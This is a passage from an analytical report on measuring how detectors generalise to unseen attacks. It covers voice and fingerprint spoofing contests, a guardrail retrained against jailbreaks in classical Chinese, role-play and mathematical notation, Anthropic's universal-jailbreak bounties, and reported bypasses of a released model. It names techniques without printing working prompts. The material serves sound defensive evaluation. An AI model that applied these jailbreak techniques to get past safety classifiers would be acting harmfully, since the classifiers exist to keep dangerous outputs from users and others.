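- For all 16 systems, Σd² is 248 and ρ is 0.64.
- For the 12 systems with a known-attack error below 1%, Σd² is 240 and ρ is 0.16.

The first figure is higher mainly because the four weakest systems did badly on everything. A buyer would probably have rejected those four anyway, and the known-attack score was little help in choosing among the other 12. With only 12 systems, the estimate is rough, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

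Most of the errors on unknown attacks came from S10, which joined short pieces of recorded speech. The other four unknown attacks, S6 to S9, used the same vocoder as S1 to S4. (A vocoder is software that builds a sound wave from a numerical description of a voice.) Eleven of the 12 systems had an average error below 1% on S6 to S9, but their errors on S10 ranged from 8.5% to 43.6%.

The reanalysis shows the same split. It leaves out systems H and I because their results on individual attacks don't match their published averages. Across the other ten systems, error on known attacks had a correlation of 0.96 with error on S6 to S9, but only 0.18 with error on S10, which worked differently from the known attacks. The known-attack score therefore predicted error well only on the new attacks that worked like the known ones.

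An average can hide such an attack. System D's average over the unknown attacks was

(4 × 0.003% + 26.142%) / 5 = 5.23%.

If the organisers had used 49 attacks like S6 to S9 alongside S10, the average would have been only 0.53%, though system D would have been just as vulnerable.

S10 was also the most damaging of the ten attacks when Wu and colleagues tested them on a voice recognition system with no detector. It raised the system's equal error rate from about 2% to 44% for women's voices and 51% for men's. The organisers generated S10 with a public toolkit, so it didn't require rare expertise.

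The unknown attacks were generally more sophisticated than the known ones, so the gap is partly due to difficulty. But S10 could be detected. In a later study on part of the same data, automatic detectors outperformed 100 human listeners on every attack except S10, which suggests that the S10 recordings contained clues the detectors weren't using.

The published errors are also somewhat too low, because the organisers used the correct answers to set a separate threshold for each attack. Using a single threshold for all ten attacks raised the equal error rate by an average of 64.9% in relative terms. Biswas's detectors had a similar problem when one threshold had to cover several kinds of text.

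After the contest, one research team reduced the error on S10 to 1.07% with a different method of analysing the frequencies in speech. This was no longer a blind test, because the contest results had already shown that S10 was the hard case. Four later systems from other researchers improved on known attacks, which were already easy, with errors of at most 0.012%, but their errors on S10 were between 10.7% and 51.1%.

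### What ASVspoof changed by 2019

*ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the third contest, which split the attacks into finer groups. A "varied" attack shared one of its two main components, the voice model or the method of producing the sound wave, with an attack in the training data. In a "wholly unknown" attack, both components were new.

The five best systems did about as well on wholly unknown attacks as on known ones. Their results on varied attacks were much less consistent, mostly because of one attack, A17, although one might expect varied attacks to be easier than wholly unknown ones. Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the wholly unknown attacks may leave traces similar to those of known attacks, or that the varied ones are peculiar in some way. In either case, the number of new components was a poor measure of how hard an attack was to detect.

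They also reported each system's result on the attack it handled worst. Their main measure combines the errors of the detector with those of the voice recognition system it protects. A value of 0 means no errors, and 1 means the detector is no better than accepting or rejecting everyone. The table covers single-model detectors.

| Detector | Cost, all attacks | Cost, worst attack (A17) |
|---|---|---|
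| T45 | 0.156 | 0.991 |
| T24 | 0.166 | 0.850 |
| T39 | 0.189 | 1.000 |
| T01 | 0.194 | 0.767 |
| B02 (organisers' baseline) | 0.261 | 0.657 |
| A perfect detector | 0.063 | 0.422 |

T45 had the lowest overall cost but was almost useless against A17. The organisers' simple baseline did worse overall than every entry in the table, but better than all of them against A17. Even a perfect detector has a cost above zero, because the voice recognition system makes its own errors.

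Another part of the contest covered replay attacks, in which the attacker plays a recording of the victim. Entries were ranked on simulated replays, but the organisers also included a hidden set of real ones. The best single-model entry, T28, had an equal error rate of 0.52% on simulated replays and 19.7% on real ones. For T44, the rate rose from 1.3% to 41.1%. One baseline's rate rose only from 11.0% to 12.7%, so it beat all the leading entries on real replays. Background noise in the real recordings probably caused much of the increase in error.

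The detector with the smallest increase in error here also performed best on real attacks, whereas in Young's comparison of guard models, the model with the smallest drop in performance did poorly on both sets of prompts.

### Fake fingerprints

Since 2009, the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University have run LivDet, a contest for software that distinguishes real fingers from artificial copies. The first three rounds used much the same materials for the copies, and entrants may have tuned their software to those materials, according to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022). In 2015 the organisers therefore added test materials that were not in the training data.

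An earlier review by the organisers, *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2016), gives the share of fakes that the leading entries missed when they wrongly rejected 1% of real fingers. These are the results for two of those entries on four scanners.

| Scanner | nogueira, known materials | nogueira, unknown materials | unina, known materials | unina, unknown materials |
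|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmatch | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Digital Persona | 16.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Green Bit | 15.2% | 23.4% | 36.1% | 53.2% |
| Biometrika | 12.6% | 20.4% | 7.5% | 19.8% |

This is very close to the proposed rule, with both rates reported at a fixed false positive rate. On the Crossmatch scanner, the two entries nearly tied on known materials, but unina missed about four times as many fakes made of unknown materials as the other entry. The known score was still more useful here than in ASVspoof, since the three entries the review compares ranked in the same order on known and unknown materials for every scanner. One reason may be that some unknown materials were closely related to known ones. For example, liquid Ecoflex appeared only in the test, but ordinary Ecoflex was in the training data.

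The same round included a complete fingerprint reader that missed 11.09% of fakes made from known recipes but only 1% of those made from unknown ones. The reader had trouble with certain colours of Play-Doh, a known material. A negative gap like this one reflects the difficulty of the known attacks more than the reader's ability to handle new ones.

From 2017, the main software contest tested only on unseen materials, which made later changes in its results harder to interpret. The three best entries missed an average of 4.75% of fakes in 2019 and 27.02% in 2021. Micheletto and colleagues attribute the increase partly to a new technique for making fakes from prints left on phone screens. But even with the older technique, the three best entries missed 17.13%. The researchers suspect this was because the training data contained no glue-like material. A score on seen materials would have helped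 to show whether the 2021 fakes were just better made.

The 2021 round also shows that "unseen" can mean different things within one contest. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) reports separate results for new materials with the old technique and new materials with the new technique. On the Green Bit scanner, an entry called JLWLivDetW missed 8.2% of the first group and 54.4% of the second. Another, LivDet21DanC1, missed 25.4% and 3.3%. The developer of LivDet21DanC1 had used additional training data, so readers can't tell from the contest's training set what that entry had seen.

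In 2025 the organisers supplied no training data, so entrants chose their own and had to declare it (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026, *LivDet2025*). One entry, Derm CL, which worked from smartphone photos of fingers, was right at least 95% of the time on three phones but only 56% on a fourth. Its declared training data included images from phones in the test, but none from the fourth.

Derm CL failed on the fourth phone because of false positives. It detected 99.9% of the fakes, more than on any other phone, but rejected 93.5% of the real fingers. Judged by detection rate alone, it would have appeared to do better on the unfamiliar phone. Fomin's probe also wrongly flagged unfamiliar office emails, though to a lesser extent.

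The 2025 round also added a separate test with digitally altered images. The organisers designed these images to fool a substitute detector, then tried them on the entries. One entry's miss rate for one material rose from 30.6% to 78.1%, while another's fell from 26.8% to 1.2%. The organisers did not adapt the images to either entry, so this was still a fixed test.

### An error rate for each type of attack

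LivDet takes its current measures from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing detectors of fake biometric samples. The standard calls the share of missed attacks the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, and defines it for one type of attack at a time, such as fakes made of one material:

APCERₜ = (attacks of type t that the detector accepts as genuine) / (all attacks of type t).

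To summarise several types, a tester takes the highest of these rates:

worst-case APCER = maxₜ APCERₜ.

Adding easy attacks cannot lower this figure. For system D in ASVspoof 2015, the same approach would give an error of 26.1% on unknown attacks instead of 5.2%.

LivDet calls its headline figures APCER, but they combine all the materials. The organisers also publish results by material, which can differ greatly from the combined figures. In 2017, the fingerprint reader with the lowest overall error missed 1.62% of all fakes but 10% of those made of Play-Doh.

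The worst-case rate has weaknesses of its own. It depends on how the tester divides attacks into types, and if there are only a few attempts of each type, one type may have a high rate by chance. It also covers only the types in the test, so system D's worst-case error would have been close to zero in a contest without S10.

### Frozen antivirus products

Antivirus testers used dates to decide which attacks were new. In its retrospective tests, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives froze each product on a set date and then tested it on malware that appeared afterwards. This is more practical than the contests above because the tester doesn't need to know anything about a vendor's training data. Malware that appears after the freeze can't have been in that data, but it may still use a known method. The same is true of prompts written after a classifier is frozen.

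Freezing a product is simple when it runs entirely on the customer's computer. It became harder as vendors moved part of their detection to their own servers, which they can update at any time. A tester can disconnect the product from those servers, but then the test no longer covers the product that customers use. If the product stays connected, the vendor may already have learned about the new malware from other customers. AI classifiers that run on a vendor's servers would be hard to freeze for the same reason.

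### Why readers could trust the two scores

The organisers of the speech and fingerprint contests had little to gain from a good result. Cagliari and Clarkson, the universities that organise LivDet, have never entered it because doing so would be a conflict of interest. A vendor that chose its own unseen attacks could pick ones like S6 to S9 and truthfully report almost no gap between seen and unseen performance.

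DARPA's evaluations and ASVspoof also gave all entrants the same training data, so everyone agreed on which attacks were known. ASVspoof 2019 banned outside speech data. LivDet relaxed this rule in 2021 by accepting entries trained on additional data, and relaxed it further in 2025. Two of the three organisations that entered in 2025 declared that they had used internal data, which outsiders can't inspect.

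The contests kept their test labels secret in different ways. DARPA's evaluations and ASVspoof sent entrants the unlabelled test data and asked for scores. LivDet's organisers collected entrants' software and ran it themselves. This is safer, because entrants who have the test data can study it for unfamiliar attacks even without labels. ASVspoof 2019 limited this risk by requiring entrants to score each recording independently of the other test recordings.

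A poor result on unknown attacks also did little harm to the entrants' reputations. Lippmann and colleagues did not say in their 1998 results which group had built which system, ASVspoof ranked its entries under code letters or numbers, and LivDet allowed anonymous entries. AI vendors would have to publish both scores under their own names, which would give them a much stronger reason to choose an easy test.

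## Classifiers in use and attacks that appear after release

Contests and antivirus tests freeze a product before the new attacks arrive. A company that runs its own classifier has no reason to freeze it and can retrain it as soon as someone notices an attack getting through, so a low score on unseen attacks might matter less than how quickly the company responds.

### A guardrail updated six times in three months

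Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, deployed a small guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters on March 30, 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, from August 2026, covers six updates to it between April and June. Sangfor ran the study with researchers from two universities and chose the study's six threats from 15 it dealt with in that period.

Three of the threats are jailbreak techniques: requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and requests in mathematical notation. The other three are harmful topics missing from the training data: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

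Sangfor's staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer feedback, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. Customers report most of the missing topics, as when a bank sees gambling requests getting through. The system also searches live traffic for topics that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar training examples x′, and calculates

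s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))].

A high score means the conversation is unlike anything in the training data. The system sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile of scores in the training data, groups similar ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations.

For each threat, staff gave at least 30 examples to a set of language models, which wrote about 4,000 training prompts. The team kept those examples out of the test set, which came from live traffic plus some harmless prompts that staff wrote. The table gives F1 scores in percent. "Before" is the version in use just before the update for that threat. The last column is the score a classifier would get by flagging everything, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

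| Threat | Before | After | Best of eight fixed guard models | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 69.8 |
| False territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 27.1 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 64.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 79.7 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 62.4 |

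The fixed models include versions of Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. On five of the six threats, the best of them beat Sangfor's guardrail until Sangfor retrained it. One reason is that the team, by its own description, built the test sets from attacks that the guardrail let through and harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged, which would make the "before" scores too low. This can't be true of every prompt, because the March version caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts. The "after" comparison is unfair in the other direction, since only Sangfor's guardrail had trained on these threats. The fixed models' low scores on territorial claims probably also reflect different policies, as Meta and Google have little reason to make their guard models block a false statement about which country a city is in.

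F1 also doesn't show whether an update improved detection or reduced false positives. For gambling, the detection rate rose from 42.6% in the March version to 98.9%, while the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For role-play, detection barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts flagged as attacks fell from 66.9% in the March version to 1.7%.

Training the guardrail on one threat did little to improve its scores on the others. Five updates for other threats raised its score on mathematical notation from 58.0 to 68.7, and the update for mathematical notation then raised it to 97.0. Public benchmarks barely reflected either the failures or the repairs. Between March and the last update, the guardrail's average score on the six threats rose from 58.3 to 97.9, while its average on six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8.

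The team also tested the guardrail on published attacks that use the three jailbreak techniques but were not in its training data. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so every flag is correct and the detection rate is F1/(2 − F1). By this calculation, the update for each technique raised detection from 59.8% to 88.6% for classical Chinese, from 79.6% to 96.0% for role-play and from 63.0% to 85.8% for mathematical notation. The updates therefore worked on other people's versions of the techniques, but the guardrail still missed about one in seven attacks that used mathematical notation.

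### Bounties and public contests

Some companies run contests that pay outsiders to attack their classifiers. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, mainly for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Contestants look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the questions on a set list.

| Test | Participants | Estimated effort | Universal jailbreaks |
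|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty | 183 | 4,720 hours | 0 |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 | 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Newer production system | not given | 1,736 hours | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5, public bounty | not given | 1,000 hours | 0 |

To test the prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took part. They spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours on it (90% confidence interval). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one strategy, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But Anthropic acknowledges in its post on the work that the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

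Nobody passed all eight levels of the public demo in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. If the demo had ended after five days, the defence would have had a perfect record. Anthropic points out that participants, unlike real attackers, had an automatic grader that showed them how well they were doing and faced classifiers that never changed during the week.

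The developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the prototype bounty was aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying weakness. Anthropic's later tests do count partial successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

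| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but this is weak evidence that it is stronger. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests.

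Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty found one with considerable effort and automated tools. As with adaptive attacks in the laboratory, a bounty in which no one succeeds shows only that those participants failed in the time they had.

Fable 5, a general model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers against cyberattacks. According to SC Media, about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.

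### The case for rapid response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should not rely on finding a defence that resists every attack, because none had done so and people had broken some of the best within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and learning to block a whole class of them from a few examples. On this view, every unseen attack soon becomes a seen one, so how quickly developers detect and repair a failure matters more than the initial score.

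Their experiment had four steps:

1. Take six jailbreak strategies and collect one successful example of each.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations for each strategy, with different harmful requests.
3. Train an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and on harmless prompts.
4. Test it on new attacks that use the same strategies, and on altered versions of those strategies.

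Averaged over three language models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered versions. The average success rate across both tests was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them.

This is good evidence that a classifier can learn a lot from one example. But the altered versions were variations on attacks it had seen, and the researchers prepared them in advance, so no attacker was responding to the repair. The refusal rate on harmless prompts barely rose, but this result may also be too favourable because the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that the researchers also used for training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that using the same source probably helped.

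*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem over ten months of 2023, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts with dates. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on new prompts that it had labelled itself reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as retraining with human labels.

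A rise of about five points in nine months is small compared with the gaps in the hold-out experiments, so publicly shared jailbreaks may change slowly enough for a classifier to keep up. However, the data are biased toward this conclusion. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on them, and the researchers sampled popular ones more often, so the same attacks kept reappearing. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. Self-labelling fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label.

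To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a language model answer other questions known to be harmful. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds of jailbreak that the detector missed.

Sangfor's guardrail is the best evidence that rapid response can work in a real product. Four of the six updates took about 16 hours and two took about 24, whereas manual updates had taken staff 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which staff handled after the system failed twice. The update times run from when staff begin to confirm a threat to when training finishes, so they exclude how long the attack went unnoticed and how long the new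 version waited for release.

### A repair at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair under much more pressure. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access, trained a new classifier with the government's involvement, and restored access on July 1.

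The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic trained it specifically to block this technique, so the figure is a detection rate on a seen attack. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often but does not say how much more often, so readers can't weigh the detection rate against the increase in false positives.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, we can learn little from this case about how a company would handle a dangerous bypass. The case does show that a repair can take more than two weeks even when a company has strong reasons to hurry, although Anthropic had to satisfy the government as well as fix the classifier.

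### When a quick repair is not enough

A simple calculation shows how the first score and the time to repair work together. Suppose attackers make λ attempts an hour over T hours. The operator notices after D hours and takes another R hours to repair the classifier. If the attack success rate is p₀ before the repair and p₁ after it, the expected number of successes is

N = λ [ p₀(D + R) + p₁(T − D − R) ].

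The figures below are invented and are based on ten attempts an hour for 30 days, with success rates of 60% before the repair and 2% after it.

| Case | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Noticed after 72 hours, repaired in 16 | 654 |
| Repair time halved to 8 hours | 608 |
| Time to notice halved to 36 hours | 446 |
| First success rate halved to 30% | 390 |
| Never noticed | 4,320 |

A faster repair helps least here because most of the delay comes before anyone notices the attack. The first score still matters a great deal because it indicates how many attacks succeed during that delay. An operator that advertises a 16-hour repair should also say how long attacks usually go unnoticed.

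Some attacks look like ordinary text, so a detector of unusual prompts is unlikely to flag them. Sangfor's team compared its system with AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that retrains itself when it detects an unusual prompt. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual in false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, so it never learned to block them. Its F1 scores on the two threats were 18.8 and 70.1, respectively.

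Counting successes also makes sense only if each one does limited harm. If a single answer could help someone build a weapon, the operator needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds before the repair, because retraining the classifier would not take the answer back. With a success rate of 0.1%, the 880 attempts in the first 88 hours would give a 59% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

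Peng and colleagues accept this limit and say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one harmful output can directly cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones, because the operator has time to react. This seems right, so the case for rapid response is much stronger for gambling advice than for the weapons questions in Anthropic's contests.

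One response is to repair the worst failures first. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft allows a higher level when no quick repair is possible.

### Attacks that nobody counts

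Live traffic includes real attackers, who choose their own methods, and real users, whose harmless requests show how many false alarms a classifier causes. But it doesn't come with labels that identify which requests are attacks. Suppose a classifier flags 900 attacks in a month and staff later discover 30 that it missed. Its detection rate appears to be 96.8%, but if another 570 attacks went unnoticed, the true rate is 60%.

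An operator could estimate how many attacks the classifier missed by reviewing a random sample of the prompts that passed. But if one in 10,000 of those is an attack, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 prompts to find one. Searching where attacks seem likely takes much less work, but it mostly finds the kinds that staff already know how to recognise.

Outsiders find some of the attacks that appear after release. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that a Russian-speaking hacker had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes tests by the security company 0DIN in which 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The decline suggests that Anthropic's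 defences improved, but the remaining 11 show that an attack can stay unfixed long after someone discovers it. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, and its counts don't show how harmful the answers were.

Reporting a bypass to the operator doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, covers a researcher's allegation that a bypass described in July still worked and that Anthropic had not answered emails about it.

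Operators and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the model's cybersecurity restrictions as broken. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that some outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It may be right, but it was judging its own product using usage records that outsiders can't see.

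The results of bounties can be just as hard to check. OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological safeguards into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants in the earlier version had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's outputs and their findings, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. Companies have good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but they could publish the number of participants, hours and successes without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

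## What the gap can and cannot predict

Operators can seldom tell from live traffic how many attacks a classifier missed, so they have to predict failures from test scores. The gap between scores on seen and unseen attacks may help, but what it predicts depends on what caused it.

### The parts of a gap

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) met the same problem with image classifiers. They built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original steps as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. To look for the cause, they wrote the difference between the two scores as a sum.

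The same sum works for detection rates. Let A be the seen test set and P the whole population of attacks of that kind, including those that nobody has collected. Let B be the unseen test set and Q its population. If d is the detection rate,

gap = d(A) − d(B) = [d(A) − d(P)] + [d(P) − d(Q)] + [d(Q) − d(B)].

- d(A) − d(P) is the memorised part. It is positive if the vendor trained on the test prompts or kept adjusting the classifier until it did well on them.
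- d(P) − d(Q) is the difference between the two populations, which may differ in kind, in difficulty or in both.
- d(Q) − d(B) is chance. With 10,000 test images it is at most about one point either way. Young had 135 new harmful prompts, so a detection rate of about a third could be off by eight points.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) breaks the difference between populations down further. In its example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The drop could come from any of three problems, all of which can also affect safety classifiers. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the model already found hard, people with the same characteristics may have different chances of having a job there, or Maryland may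 have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia.

| Cause | Example for a safety classifier | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard cases that training covered | Polite requests are rare in the seen set and common in the unseen one | Give those cases more weight in training |
| A different label for the same text | One test counts a request for an undeserved refund as harmful and the other doesn't | Agree on a policy and relabel |
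| Cases that training did not cover | The unseen set contains encoded text | Collect examples and retrain |

To measure each cause, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones. The examples that it can't place with confidence form a shared population M. Let R_P(x) be the error rate on input x in the old population and R_Q(x) the error rate on the same input in the new one. With E for an average over a population, the rise in error is

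E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_M[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_M[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_M[R_Q]),

with the terms in the same order as the rows of the table. The method needs enough shared examples. Fomin's datasets were so easy to tell apart that a split between two of them might rest on very few prompts.

### Rewriting the seen prompts

A tester can check for memorised prompts by rewording each one without changing its meaning and comparing scores on the two versions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this method on language models deliberately trained on a benchmark's questions. After a correction, those models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the rewrites, while models trained only on the benchmark's official training questions scored 1.2 points lower on the original wording.

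The correction subtracts the same difference for a clean model, meaning one that never trained on the questions. Without it, the test would have produced many false positives. On the HellaSwag benchmark, rewriting made the questions harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the rewrites.

A tester who has no clean model can use a private set of prompts instead. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) writes new private prompts, rewrites them by the same rules as the public ones to measure how much rewriting alone lowers the score, and allows for some mismatch between the two sets. For example, a classifier might score 12 points higher on public prompts than on their rewrites, and 5 points higher on private prompts than on theirs. If the tester allows a mismatch of 3 points, the advantage from familiar wording is between 4 and 10 points, before accounting for sampling error.

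Opoku and Banahene also found a serious limit to all tests of this kind. They leaked 100 test questions into the training data of four language models and repeated the training four times for each. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but it also rose by 19 points on paraphrases that were not in the training data. Comparing originals with rewrites shows only the 6-point difference and, by their estimate, misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. A classifier that does equally well on originals and rewrites may therefore still have learned the test prompts.

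These models answered mathematics questions, so the hidden share could be larger or smaller for a classifier that only labels prompts. Jailbreaks are also harder to rewrite than mathematics questions, because a rewrite that breaks the jailbreak's mechanism is no longer the same attack.

### Comparing with models that trained on neither set

To correct for difficulty, a tester can give both test sets to other models. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, do this in four steps:

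1. Test a group of reference models on the public benchmark and on a comparison set.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the comparison set.
3. Test the suspect model on the comparison set and read its expected benchmark score off the curve.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.

In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the benchmark and 60% on the comparison set, a gap of 12 points. But reference models that score 60% on the comparison set usually score only 37% on the benchmark. The model's benchmark score is therefore 35 points too high, and the raw gap captures only 12 of those points because the comparison set is easier.

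The comparison set can be rewrites, new questions of the same kind or a different benchmark for the same task. In tests on models with known leaks, Dekoninck and colleagues detected 89% of the affected models with rewrites and 98% with new questions. This fits Opoku and Banahene's finding that rewrites miss much of the effect.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to the drop in CIFAR-10 scores by testing models trained on neither the original set nor its replacement. These models lost less accuracy on the new images than models trained on the original set, but they still lost some. Part of the drop therefore came from training on the original set, and part came from the new images being harder. For safety classifiers, the closest comparison so far is by Waibl and colleagues, who found that specialised systems lost only slightly more on hand-written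 prompts than general language models did.

Testers can also try to make the two sets equally hard, but this is difficult. Recht and colleagues had about ten people judge whether each image matched its label, and used the share who agreed as a measure of how easy the image was. They then chose new images with the same range of shares as the originals. Accuracy was still 11.8 points lower on the new images than on the originals, on average. When they chose only the images with the highest agreement, it was 2.1 points higher.

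Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to this matching step. Because the ratings were noisy, some of the new images had won high agreement by luck and were harder than they seemed. When 40 people rated each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues put the drop at 11.7 points, of which only 3.6 remained unexplained after they corrected for this bias. Anyone who draws an unseen test set from a pool of harder attacks and matches it to the seen set with a few noisy ratings will overstate the gap for the same reason.

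### Training with and without the suspect data

The most direct control is to train the classifier twice, once with the test prompts and once without them. *LeakScale* (2026) treats exposure to test items as an intervention and measures how much it changes the score. Measuring the effect is important because a prompt can be in the training data without affecting the classifier's behaviour.

The effect of a leak varies widely. In another of Opoku and Banahene's experiments, training two small models on half of the test questions increased the advantage of the public wording by 2.0 points in one model and 4.3 in the other, though the 4.3 could have been chance. The advantage also spread to questions that had not leaked, so comparing leaked and unleaked questions within one model can underestimate the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that a model can forget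 leaked questions as training continues, although an effect remained for questions that appeared 144 times. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) adds that a public base model may already have been trained on the benchmark, in which case a leak experiment measures only the effect of further exposure. So if a vendor admits that test prompts were in its training data, readers still don't know how much this raised the score.

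Together, the controls can divide a gap into its parts. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of seen attacks and 35% of unseen ones, a gap of 55 points. These figures and the others here are invented.

- A version that trained without the seen test prompts detects 82% of them, so memorisation accounts for 8 points.
- A reference classifier that trained on neither set detects 75% of the seen attacks and 60% of the unseen ones, so difficulty accounts for about 15 points.
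- The remaining 32 points come from unfamiliar kinds of attack, apart from chance.

The operator will lose the 8 points as soon as the classifier is in use, even if attackers send only familiar kinds of attack. It will lose the 15 points only if real attacks are as hard as those in the test. The 32 points may shrink after retraining, just as Akhi's detector improved with 24 examples. The split is approximate because it assumes that harder prompts lower both classifiers' scores by the same number of points, which can't be true if the reference classifier already misses nearly everything.

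### When the seen score predicts the unseen one

Although every image model did worse on the new test sets, the order of the models hardly changed. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that scores 80% on the original images would score about 69% on the new ones. Each extra point on the original test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against memorisation as the main cause of the gap, because years of tuning to the original test should have made later models gain less on the new images.

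Miller and colleagues found similar lines in a study of more than 3,000 models that classified everyday objects, satellite photos and wild animals. On four sets of new images, a line explained at least 99% of the variation in the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

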